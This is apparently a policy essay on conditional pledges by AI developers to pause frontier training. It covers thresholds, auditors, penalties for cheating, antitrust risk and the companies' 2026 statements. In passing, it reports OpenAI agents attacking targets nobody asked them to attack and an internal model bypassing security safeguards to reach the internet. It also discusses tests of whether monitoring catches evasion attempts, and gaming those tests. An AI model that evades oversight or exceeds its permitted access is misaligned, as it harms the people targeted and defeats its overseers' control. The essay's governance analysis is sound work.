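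A failed test is also easier to manipulate than a count of signatures. A company that is behind might want a pause to catch up, and the leader might want one to protect its position. Developers could also train models to pass the tests. A single auditor with private tests should reduce both problems. A developer could still break the contract and pay the penalty, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue.

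### The rush before the start date

Developers need some notice before a pause, to warn customers and find other uses for their chips. They can also use that time to train faster. If they double their speed during 30 days' notice, they gain an extra month of progress, so a six-month pause delays them by only five months. With the 90 days' notice in the nuclear ban treaty, doubling their speed would cancel out a three-month pause.

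The rush can begin before the notice period if companies sign openly, because everyone can see that the trigger is getting close, whereas sealed signatures give less warning.

If a clause against rushing binds each company only from the day it signs, a company can still train as fast as it can and sign last. A backdated baseline keeps this from raising the company's limit by measuring every company against a period that ended before the pledge became public. For example, suppose a stepped pledge calls for a 40% slowdown, and a company that normally uses 100 units of computing power a month for training doubles this to 200 just before signing. A 40% cut from its latest month would let it use 120 units, more than it normally does, while the same cut from the earlier period would limit it to 60.

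For a full pause, the baseline can determine how long each company stops. A company that did three months' worth of training in the final month could have to stay paused for two extra months. The auditor could also record a digital fingerprint of every model's weights on the start date. After the pause, a company that released a model whose fingerprint wasn't recorded would have to show when it trained that model.

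Any base period favours somebody, as 1990 favoured Russia under the Kyoto Protocol. A company that was between large training runs at the time would get an unfairly low baseline, so a yearly average is safer than a single month's figure.

### When the pause should end

In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn objects that Anthropic never specified what safety research would have to achieve before work could resume. Hahn argues that a pause without such criteria only postpones the problem.

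Scher and colleagues suggest some criteria for ending a pause. They would want researchers to have been solving alignment problems for years, a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligent AI, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They accept that this could take decades. Companies that pledge to pause can't wait that long, because outsiders would catch up within months.

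A safety test that an auditor could apply within months would have to be more modest. For example, it could require a company's monitoring to catch a set share of deliberate attempts to evade it. The drafter must then decide whether each company can restart when it passes or must wait until all have passed. If companies can restart separately, each has a strong reason to invest in safety, but also to train for the test, and the first to pass gains a lead. If they must restart together, a company that is behind might fail on purpose.

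A fixed end date avoids these arguments. A board also knows exactly what it is agreeing to, which probably makes signing easier. But the pause may end with nothing solved.

A drafter can combine the two by setting a short pause and letting the companies extend it if the test shows they need more time. Each extension should have its own participation threshold, since some members may not want to continue. The Genocide Convention has a similar structure. Its first term was ten years, and it now renews every five years for the states that haven't given notice to leave.

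### When a member leaves

The Genocide Convention, which needed 20 parties to enter into force, also lapses if departures leave it with fewer than 16. Most treaties have no such clause. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, they don't end merely because their membership has fallen below the number needed to take effect.

Article 55 would be a bad default for a pledge, because a developer that agreed to pause only alongside three rivals would have to stay paused after two of them had left. An automatic collapse clause protects the developer from this and can also deter its rivals from leaving. The table shows one developer's payoffs in the model over a whole pause if it stays or leaves.

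| Threshold | Developers pausing | Stays | Leaves, and the others stay paused | Leaves, and the pause ends if fewer than the threshold remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| m = 4 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| m = 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

When m = 5, a developer that leaves under the collapse clause loses 10 instead of gaining 6. When m = 4 and all five developers are pausing, any one of them can leave without ending the pause and gain 6, so each has a reason to leave first. Once one has left, each of the other four would lose 6 by leaving too. With m = 4, the clause therefore protects a pause of four developers but not a pause of all five.

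The drafter could avoid a spare member by making the pause end if any developer that was pausing at the start leaves. But the remaining four might then agree to keep pausing, and a developer that expected them to do so would leave anyway.

The Genocide Convention needed 20 members to take effect but ends only if membership falls below 16, a gap deliberately left so that it can survive a few departures. This makes sense for a treaty whose members don't gain by leaving. In a pledge that needs five developers to start and four to continue, a similar gap would let one developer leave while the others remained bound. A company may also leave through bankruptcy or a takeover, so a better safeguard is a grace period of a few weeks in which the others can find a replacement before the pause ends.

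### The last weeks

A developer that secretly resumes training can benefit until the auditor notices and the others restart. In a six-month pause by all five developers, each member gets a benefit of about 1.7 a month, while one that secretly trains gets about 2.7. If the pause collapses a month after the cheating starts, a developer that cheats at the beginning gets 2.7 in total instead of 10, but one that waits until less than 1.6 months are left gains more by cheating than by continuing to pause.

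In general, cheating is worthwhile when the time left in the pause is less than 1.6 times the delay before the pause collapses, including any grace period. With a two-month delay, it is worthwhile for more than half of a six-month pause. If the delay is longer than 3.75 months, it is worthwhile from the first day.

A known end date makes this worse. If everyone expects the others to cheat in the last six weeks, those weeks have no value to anyone, and the weeks before them become the new end. In theory, repeating this reasoning undoes the whole pause. Companies may not reason that far ahead, but a drafter shouldn't depend on that.

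The auditor could choose the end date at random and keep it secret, but that would make planning awkward for companies, and a deposit is simpler. Each month of undetected training gains a cheater at most 1, so the deposit has to exceed 1 for each month of delay. With a one-month delay, a deposit of slightly more than a tenth of what the pause is worth to each developer would be enough, provided the auditor keeps it until a final inspection at least a month after the pause ends.

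## Whether competition law allows it

The main legal difficulty with these pledges is the condition that rivals pause too, which is also what makes them worth signing. Competition law has little bearing on a company that decides by itself to stop training, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. But a promise to pause once four of six developers have bound themselves looks more like an offer, and each rival's signature looks like an acceptance. American law treats an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as one of the most serious violations of competition law.

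Companies that paused together would struggle to present it as a coincidence. When competitors act alike without a written agreement, courts look for signs of an unwritten one, such as conduct that would hurt each company unless the others did the same. A pause fits that description in the five-developer model, where a developer gets −6 if it pauses alone but each gets 10 if all five pause. A plaintiff could cite Anthropic's June essay instead of the model, since it makes the same case against stopping alone.

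### Limits on output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their justification.

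Limits on output belong to the second group, along with price fixing, because they have the same effect. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake a third less bread, the price rises even though they never agreed on a price. A pause would leave today's models on sale, but Felstead also counts agreements to limit product development as output restrictions.

Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that price fixing and output limits among competitors "are ordinarily condemned as a matter of law". The case, which concerned a cap on televised college football games, is slightly more helpful to AI companies than the quotation suggests. The Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things. But the NCAA still lost, and AI developers would find it harder than a sports league to argue that their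 product depends on cooperation, since they already develop their models separately.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI differs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from these companies. But until a court rules on that argument, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, class actions, lawsuits by individual states, and damages of three times the customers' losses.

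### Inviting rivals to collude

Suppose Company A publishes a conditional pledge and nobody signs it. There is no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair methods of competition" under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and it has used that power against companies that invited rivals to collude, even when the rivals never accepted.

In 2004, Valassis and News America, which printed nearly all the coupon booklets in American Sunday newspapers, were in a price war. On a call with investors, Valassis's chief executive said the company would stop undercutting News America's prices to win its existing customers if News America left Valassis's customers alone, but would otherwise resume the price war. The FTC charged Valassis in 2006 with inviting its rival to collude, and Valassis settled.

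The FTC's 2010 case against U-Haul, which rents trucks to people moving house, was similar. U-Haul's chairman had told investors that the company would keep its rates up for a while to give its competitor Budget time to follow. He had also told managers to contact Budget directly. U-Haul settled as well.

A conditional pledge has the same structure as Valassis's announcement. In both, a company offers to hold back if its rival does, and says it will compete again if the rival doesn't. Making the pledge public is not a defence by itself, since both companies spoke on calls that anyone could follow. The FTC objected partly because Valassis gave details that investors didn't need.

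A pledge to pause may be easier to defend because it doesn't mention prices, and because governments, staff and customers have good reasons to want the details. American law also protects companies that jointly ask for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. A pledge that asks Congress to require a pause once certain conditions are met is therefore much safer than one that takes effect when rivals sign. The two FTC cases are fairly weak precedents, because both ended in settlements without a court deciding whether the statements were illegal.

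The penalty for a rejected invitation to collude is usually mild. Valassis and U-Haul had to promise not to make such invitations again, and neither paid a fine to the FTC. But in 2012 a federal appeals court let a U-Haul customer in Massachusetts sue over the same conduct under state consumer law.

The legal risk grows as soon as a second company signs. An agreement can break Section 1 even if nobody ever carries it out, so the government could in principle challenge a pledge that has only two of its four required signatures, even if it never gets the rest. Customers would have no losses to claim for until a pause began.

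### The lawsuit over pacing

Customers have already sued over much vaguer statements than a pledge. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies largely reached an agreement to slow down on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three endorsed it. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

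According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, the American term for competition law. A company that publicly asks for permission gives its opponents evidence that it knew it might need it.

The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. The four leaders endorsed a slower pace without giving a number, a date or a threshold, which makes their statements nearly useless as pledges but fairly easy to defend in court. A pledge with all six parts would be much harder to defend. Felstead similarly argues that commitment, verification and penalties for leaving make a pause work but also prove that an agreement exists.

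### Four designs, from safest to riskiest

| Design | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A duty set by statute | No, each company is obeying the law | Very low |
| Parallel unilateral pledges | No, if each company would stop whatever the others did | Low, but higher if the pledges contain a trigger |
| Separate contracts with a common auditor | Arguably | Considerable |
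| A signed agreement | Yes, in writing | Highest |

Felstead writes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of capability. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

**Parallel unilateral pledges.** Companies may lawfully watch their rivals and follow them, as long as they haven't agreed to. This allows a cautious substitute for a trigger. Company A pauses unconditionally for one month, then decides alone whether to continue. In the five-developer model, pausing alone for six months gives a payoff of −6, so pausing alone for one month gives only −1. If the others follow, A can renew its pause. But if A announces this plan in advance, it faces the same legal problem as Valassis.

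In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme for pausing after a failed safety test, each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor. Felstead finds this more defensible than a signed agreement between developers, but warns that one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. Courts can also find an agreement between competitors who exchange promises through a third party. In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded leading toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker wanted assurance that its rivals would do the same, so that it wouldn't lose those sales to them, and Toys "R" Us passed the assurances along. In 2000, an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had agreed with each other. An auditor that tells each developer when enough rivals have signed would play a worryingly similar role.

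A pause that depends on a safety test is probably easier to defend than one that depends on signatures alone. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to product standards, and a model that fails a test has something wrong with it. A pause triggered by signatures stops every signatory, whether or not its own model is dangerous.

**A signed agreement** is the riskiest design, because a plaintiff can use the contract to prove that the companies agreed. The strongest pledges in the earlier models are also the most exposed to legal challenge, because a high threshold and a trigger set that includes every close rival leave customers with few alternatives during the pause.

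Three optional clauses would add to the legal risk. Paying a holdout to pause resembles paying a competitor to stay out of the market. A promise not to supply outsiders with computing power could be an illegal boycott. Sealed signatures could hurt a company's defence, because secret dealings among competitors look worse to a court than public ones. A drafter could leave these clauses out or move them into a request for legislation.

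### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and its examples include limits on "technical development". A concerted practice can fall short of an agreement, so public pledges that rivals visibly follow might qualify. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard, although they hadn't fixed any prices. Article 101 allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves substantial competition. Companies therefore have a clearer way to defend a restriction by its benefits than they do under *Professional Engineers*, but a pause by all the leading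 developers would have trouble meeting the last condition.

### Where official relief stands

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, with comments due by 24 April. Their announcement didn't mention AI safety, but several submissions did. The International Center for Law & Economics noted that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they included only publicly released ones. It suggested that antitrust worries may prevent joint work on unreleased models. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

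In September, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and he asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. They may have had different measures in mind, since a company can let in evaluators without an agreement with its rivals, but a joint limit on training requires one.

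Politicians have mostly been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Huamani reports that Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Congress had been more receptive earlier in the year, when senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

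In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a panel of antitrust experts' views on agreements to slow AI down. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help, for example through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. One panellist doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition, given the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers*.

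A favourable letter would give limited protection because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The September lawsuit could have gone ahead even if the companies had had one. Only Congress can reliably protect signatories from customers' claims. A drafter could still make the pledge conditional on a favourable letter, as companies make mergers conditional on approval, so that nobody has to pause before the government has reviewed the plan. But this would let the government veto the pause, and the present administration might do so.

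Companies have more legal room to cooperate on safety measures that fall short of a pause. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues allow more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Mercatus Center wants courts to apply the rule of reason to coordination on safety testing, with safe harbours where appropriate. Companies could therefore start with shared tests and a common auditor, and wait to promise a pause until they have legal cover for it.

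### The case against an exemption

Critics of an exemption fear that a pause would protect the companies already in the lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. One of the Chamber's panellists noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

In the five-developer model, a pause could be profitable even if it did nothing for safety. Suppose each developer's loss of 10 from pausing is 13 in sales lost to rivals minus 3 saved on training. If all five pause, none loses sales to the others, so each gains 3. Customers pay the same for models that have stopped improving. An outsider can't easily tell a group pausing for profit from one sincerely worried about safety, because both would sign the same pledge.

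How serious this worry is depends on whom the pledge binds. If Anthropic and OpenAI pause while everyone else continues, they lose their lead within months. A pledge that also binds their closest pursuers protects that lead much better, and it allows a longer and more useful pause. So the rule of including every developer that could catch up before the pause ends is good for safety but also for incumbents.

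A pledge would do less damage to competition if the pause were short and developers that are far behind could keep working. The auditor should collect each company's commercial information without sharing it with the others. Companies could also promise not to raise prices during the pause, but each would have to decide this alone, because American law bars competitors from agreeing on prices, even maximum prices. Felstead wants safety coordination to be possible but opposes a general exemption from competition law, and argues for a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

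## Testing the statements companies made in 2026

Vague statements about slowing down are fairly safe in court, but rivals can't rely on them. Michaël Trazzi asked for something firmer in September 2025, when he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He wanted Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. That would be a minimum-participation pledge with a threshold of every major AI company. Other campaigns put their demands to governments. Team Human, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as a public movement, wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

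None of the main statements AI companies made in 2026 is a complete pledge of this kind. The table compares each statement with the six parts of a usable pledge, and a dash marks a missing part.

| Statement | Act promised | Threshold number | Trigger set | Certifier | Start date | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | A pause, which he would probably advocate | All | "The whole world" | – | – | – |
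| Anthropic's safety policy, February | A delay "as needed" | All | Competitors with highly capable models | Anthropic | When Anthropic decides the condition holds | Once it matches their precautions |
| Anthropic Institute, June | A slowdown or pause, which it "expects" | – | Developers "at or near the frontier" | Required, but not named | – | "Temporarily" |
| Staff statement, July | Neither | – | – | – | – | – |
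| Amodei's essay, September | Slower progress | – | Companies in democracies, then other countries | Embedded evaluators | – | – |
| Replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis | Slower progress, in principle | – | – | – | – | – |
| White House accord, September | Neither | No trigger | Six signatories, but no trigger | An auditor for each company | Deadlines from 31 December | – |
| Anthropic's own steps, November | Slower progress | No trigger | No trigger | – | Already begun | January at the earliest, and 14 days for each new model |

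The only threshold in the table is "all". Only the White House accord lists companies, and no party's obligations under it depend on another party's.

### What Anthropic promised after February

Anthropic's original safety policy set out the safeguards its models would need at each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation, and this requirement did not depend on what rivals did.

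The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor, a board member explained that Anthropic preferred to respond flexibly rather than commit itself in advance.

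Anthropic gave up some of its promises to stop, but an appendix to the policy still describes two situations in which it will delay development and deployment. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
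- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of this kind, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The second promise has a participation trigger, though it requires competitors to have strong precautions rather than to pause. It is in one way firmer than the June sentence, because Anthropic writes that it "will" delay, not just that it expects to. But a single competitor without strong precautions would release Anthropic from it. With four relevant competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of having strong precautions, the condition would hold only 24% of the time.

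Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are more careful than others. OpenAI was less than one point behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's index in September, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no one would catch up soon. If OpenAI had excellent precautions and a third company had poor ones, Anthropic would not be obliged to delay.

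Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure. A drafter could improve the second promise by letting an auditor decide and by counting only competitors that could catch up during the delay.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. A rival deciding whether to sign a pledge with Anthropic has to consider this history. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board can approve a change and publish it the day it takes effect, so a rival might get no warning. A pledge should therefore require companies to give notice before they withdraw.

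Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require one. It could therefore sign a conditional pledge without rewriting the policy.

### Pausing if everyone else does

At Davos in January, Hassabis came close to saying what Trazzi wanted. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to a passage from Robert Wright's newsletter quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

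Hassabis then added a harder condition. A pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", he said, "at least on some kind of minimum standards". Agreeing on minimum standards is somewhat easier than agreeing to stop, but the condition still falls far short of a list of companies that would have to pause. Hassabis also said only that he would advocate a pause. Google's board could disagree with him, and a pledge has to come from whoever controls the company's computing power.

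By July he had a more concrete proposal. Semafor reported that he wanted an American standards body to receive new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown. His proposal resembles the scheme in which a failed safety test starts a pause, so it would need a rule for what counts as a failure as well as a list of participants.

The Anthropic Institute's June sentence also depends on verification systems, which Anthropic wants to be strong enough to stop anyone from using a coordinated slowdown to get ahead secretly. Even if OpenAI and Google stopped tomorrow, Anthropic could correctly say that these systems don't exist yet. Anthropic did promise to help build them and to organise discussions with other AI companies and policymakers.

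### Support for a slower pace

In July, staff from competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its 1,171 signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

The signatories ask for tools but do not ask anyone to use them, and they do not promise to pause or slow progress. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence of how many people would join the staff pledge proposed in May, under which researchers would stop work once enough colleagues at every laboratory had agreed. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

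In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing would mean companies taking enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote. He said his views had changed because AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

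Anthropic's only unconditional promise was to accept embedded evaluators. For companies in democracies, Amodei proposed "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", but he didn't say how many companies would have to accept them or how strict they should be. He wrote that his three steps need not happen strictly in order, so Anthropic isn't requiring an agreement with China before companies in democracies can begin.

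Musk, Altman and Hassabis replied within nine hours. Berkowitz quotes Musk as saying "Dario is right" and Altman as saying "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Musk's reply is the most informative because he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

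1. Controls on what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use.
2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the others.

None of this requires a company to train more slowly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord amounts to six separate promises made on the same day, because Google has to hire an auditor even if the other five companies don't.

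The agreement the companies made in early December may still be useful to someone drafting a pledge. Stan reports that they agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. If they keep to those dates, every American company in the trigger sets suggested earlier will soon have an outside auditor. These auditors would not automatically be able to certify a pause. Each company hires its own, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to discuss a common certifier, within the limits of competition law.

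### Sincere or convenient?

Supporters can reasonably see these statements as a first step towards an agreement. In the five-developer model, a pause can fail simply because each developer expects the others to refuse. Schulman similarly wrote that the staff statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Voluntary policies can also lead to binding rules. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks, including Anthropic's, served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

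Wright noted that AI safety advocates had applauded Hassabis's answer. He supports a pause himself, but he called the answer "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon.

A sincere company and an insincere one can make the same statement, so rivals learn very little from it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a company would pause. If all sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would publish such a statement, reading it should raise the rival's estimate only to 53%.

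Other critics point to the timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, days before its June essay. Anthropic may have wanted to look responsible, or to slow its rivals while it was ahead. But the timing is weak evidence of insincerity, because investors may not want to hear that a company might stop building its main product.

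On the evening of the September endorsements, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic, as a test, to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt.

The challenge is fair for anything a company can do alone, such as letting in evaluators or delaying an AI model, but not for a joint limit on training, which might be illegal. A company could also sincerely want a collective slowdown yet refuse to slow down alone, as every developer in the theoretical model does. Sacks argues that slowing down helps America's adversaries, so he was daring the companies to do something he considers harmful.

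### Telling whether a trigger is reachable

A demanding condition doesn't show that a company is insincere, since unanimity can be the best choice when every developer is likely to be willing. The suspicious conditions are those that require someone who will certainly refuse and whose refusal would do little harm. Four questions help to identify them:

1. Can the company list the developers whose signatures would satisfy the condition?
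2. If a developer on the list would refuse on any terms, would the pause be pointless without it?
3. Could anyone other than the company establish, using methods that exist now, that the condition has been met?
4. Could the signatures arrive early enough for the pause to be useful?

If the answer to the second question is "no", the company can drop that developer from the list. A company that insists on keeping the developer has probably chosen the condition because nobody can meet it. If the answer is "yes", the condition may be impossible to meet, but the company isn't necessarily making excuses.

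An American company might insist that Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all join. That condition is reasonable for a nine-month pause, but with a three-month pause it looks like an excuse not to pause, because probably none of the three would have time to catch up.

Hassabis's January condition fails the first question because nobody can list all the signatures that agreement by the whole world would require. The second promise in Anthropic's policy fails the third question because Anthropic is the only judge. Anthropic's June sentence also fails the third question if it requires proof that nobody anywhere is training in secret. If it requires only that evaluators inside each company find no prohibited training, it could pass fairly soon.

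Anyone who doubts a company's statement can also offer the company easier terms, such as a short pause that takes effect only if every rival able to catch up in time also stops. If the company still refuses, it should explain its other objections.

### What Anthropic did without a trigger

On 30 November, Anthropic announced two steps that don't depend on its rivals. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has put off pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable.

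If the delay stopped Anthropic's progress completely from the announcement until 1 January, the company would miss out on a gain of a little over one point on Epoch AI's index, assuming its usual rate of progress. That is more than its lead over OpenAI in September. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving the models it has already pretrained.

The 14-day wait slows research less, because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. If a new model would make their work 20% faster, waiting two weeks would lose them less than three days' worth of research. Amodei calls the wait experimental, and Lotz describes it as a small first step towards a speed limit.

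These steps are stronger evidence of Anthropic's intentions than its earlier statements were. If half of sincere companies but only a tenth of insincere ones would accept such a delay, a rival that initially thought Anthropic was 50% likely to be sincere should raise its estimate to 83%. Those figures are invented, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the delay overlaps with a gap that Anthropic had planned anyway, though METR's staff inside the company might be able to.

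OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Amodei stressed that no such incident had prompted Anthropic's decision. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but these proposals did not commit OpenAI to matching Anthropic's delay.

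Pausing alone for a short time can be worthwhile if it persuades others to join. In the five-developer model, a developer that pauses alone for one month loses 1, while a six-month pause by all five gains each of them 10. Pausing alone for a month is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the full pause by more than ten percentage points. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a similar argument on a larger scale. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the effort is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race anyway.

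Amodei rejects that plan. In the essay that announced the delay, he wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others did. The two are compatible if Anthropic would always choose slowing down over pausing. Amodei may also have meant a long or permanent halt, not a pause of a few months. His first reason would largely no longer apply if Chinese companies paused too, but the other two still would. A rival should therefore ask whether Anthropic would still consider a pause if everyone near the frontier agreed to one.

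### The June sentence as a complete pledge

Anthropic could answer that question by signing something like the text below. Every choice in italics is illustrative, and another drafter might choose differently.

> 1. During the pause, Anthropic will not *train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations*, *use AI models for research on more capable ones*, or *publish the weights of its best models*.
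> 2. The pause takes effect if *all three* of *Anthropic, OpenAI and Google* deposit this pledge with the auditor, in substantially the same form, by *31 March 2027*. A parent company and its subsidiaries count as one developer.
> 3. *METR* will certify the signatures. It will have *access similar to an employee's* at each company and will report *every month* on whether it has found prohibited work. No company may redact or delay METR's verdict.
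> 4. The pause begins *30 days* after certification. From the day it signs, Anthropic will not use more computing power for training than its *monthly average over the year before this pledge became public*.
> 5. The pause lasts *three months*. It will last *nine months* in total if *xAI, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek* all join before the first three months end.
> 6. The pause ends early for everyone if any developer whose participation it requires resumes prohibited work and does not stop within *two weeks*. A developer that conceals such work loses a deposit of *$1 billion*.
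> 7. Before certification, Anthropic may withdraw by giving *60 days'* public notice. The auditor will not certify the pledge until *the Justice Department says it does not intend to challenge the pledge*.

The first stage uses the smallest trigger set suggested earlier, and the second uses the largest. The first stage therefore leaves out Anthropic's requirement that laboratories in multiple countries take part. If Google refused to sign, Anthropic and OpenAI would have no obligation to pause, and they would know which company had prevented the pause.

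The third clause requires less than the June sentence seems to, because METR couldn't rule out training on hidden chips. OpenAI would have to give METR much wider access than it does now, and Google would have to accept evaluators on the same terms. Anthropic might reasonably want a stricter check before it agreed to the nine-month version.

The seventh clause gives a hostile administration a veto, but without it a company's lawyers would probably advise against signing.

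Amodei might still refuse because the first clause requires a pause. He could instead offer to run training and research at half their normal speed for six months, which would delay progress as much as stopping for three months. The auditor would then have to measure how fast each company was working, which is harder than checking whether it had stopped.
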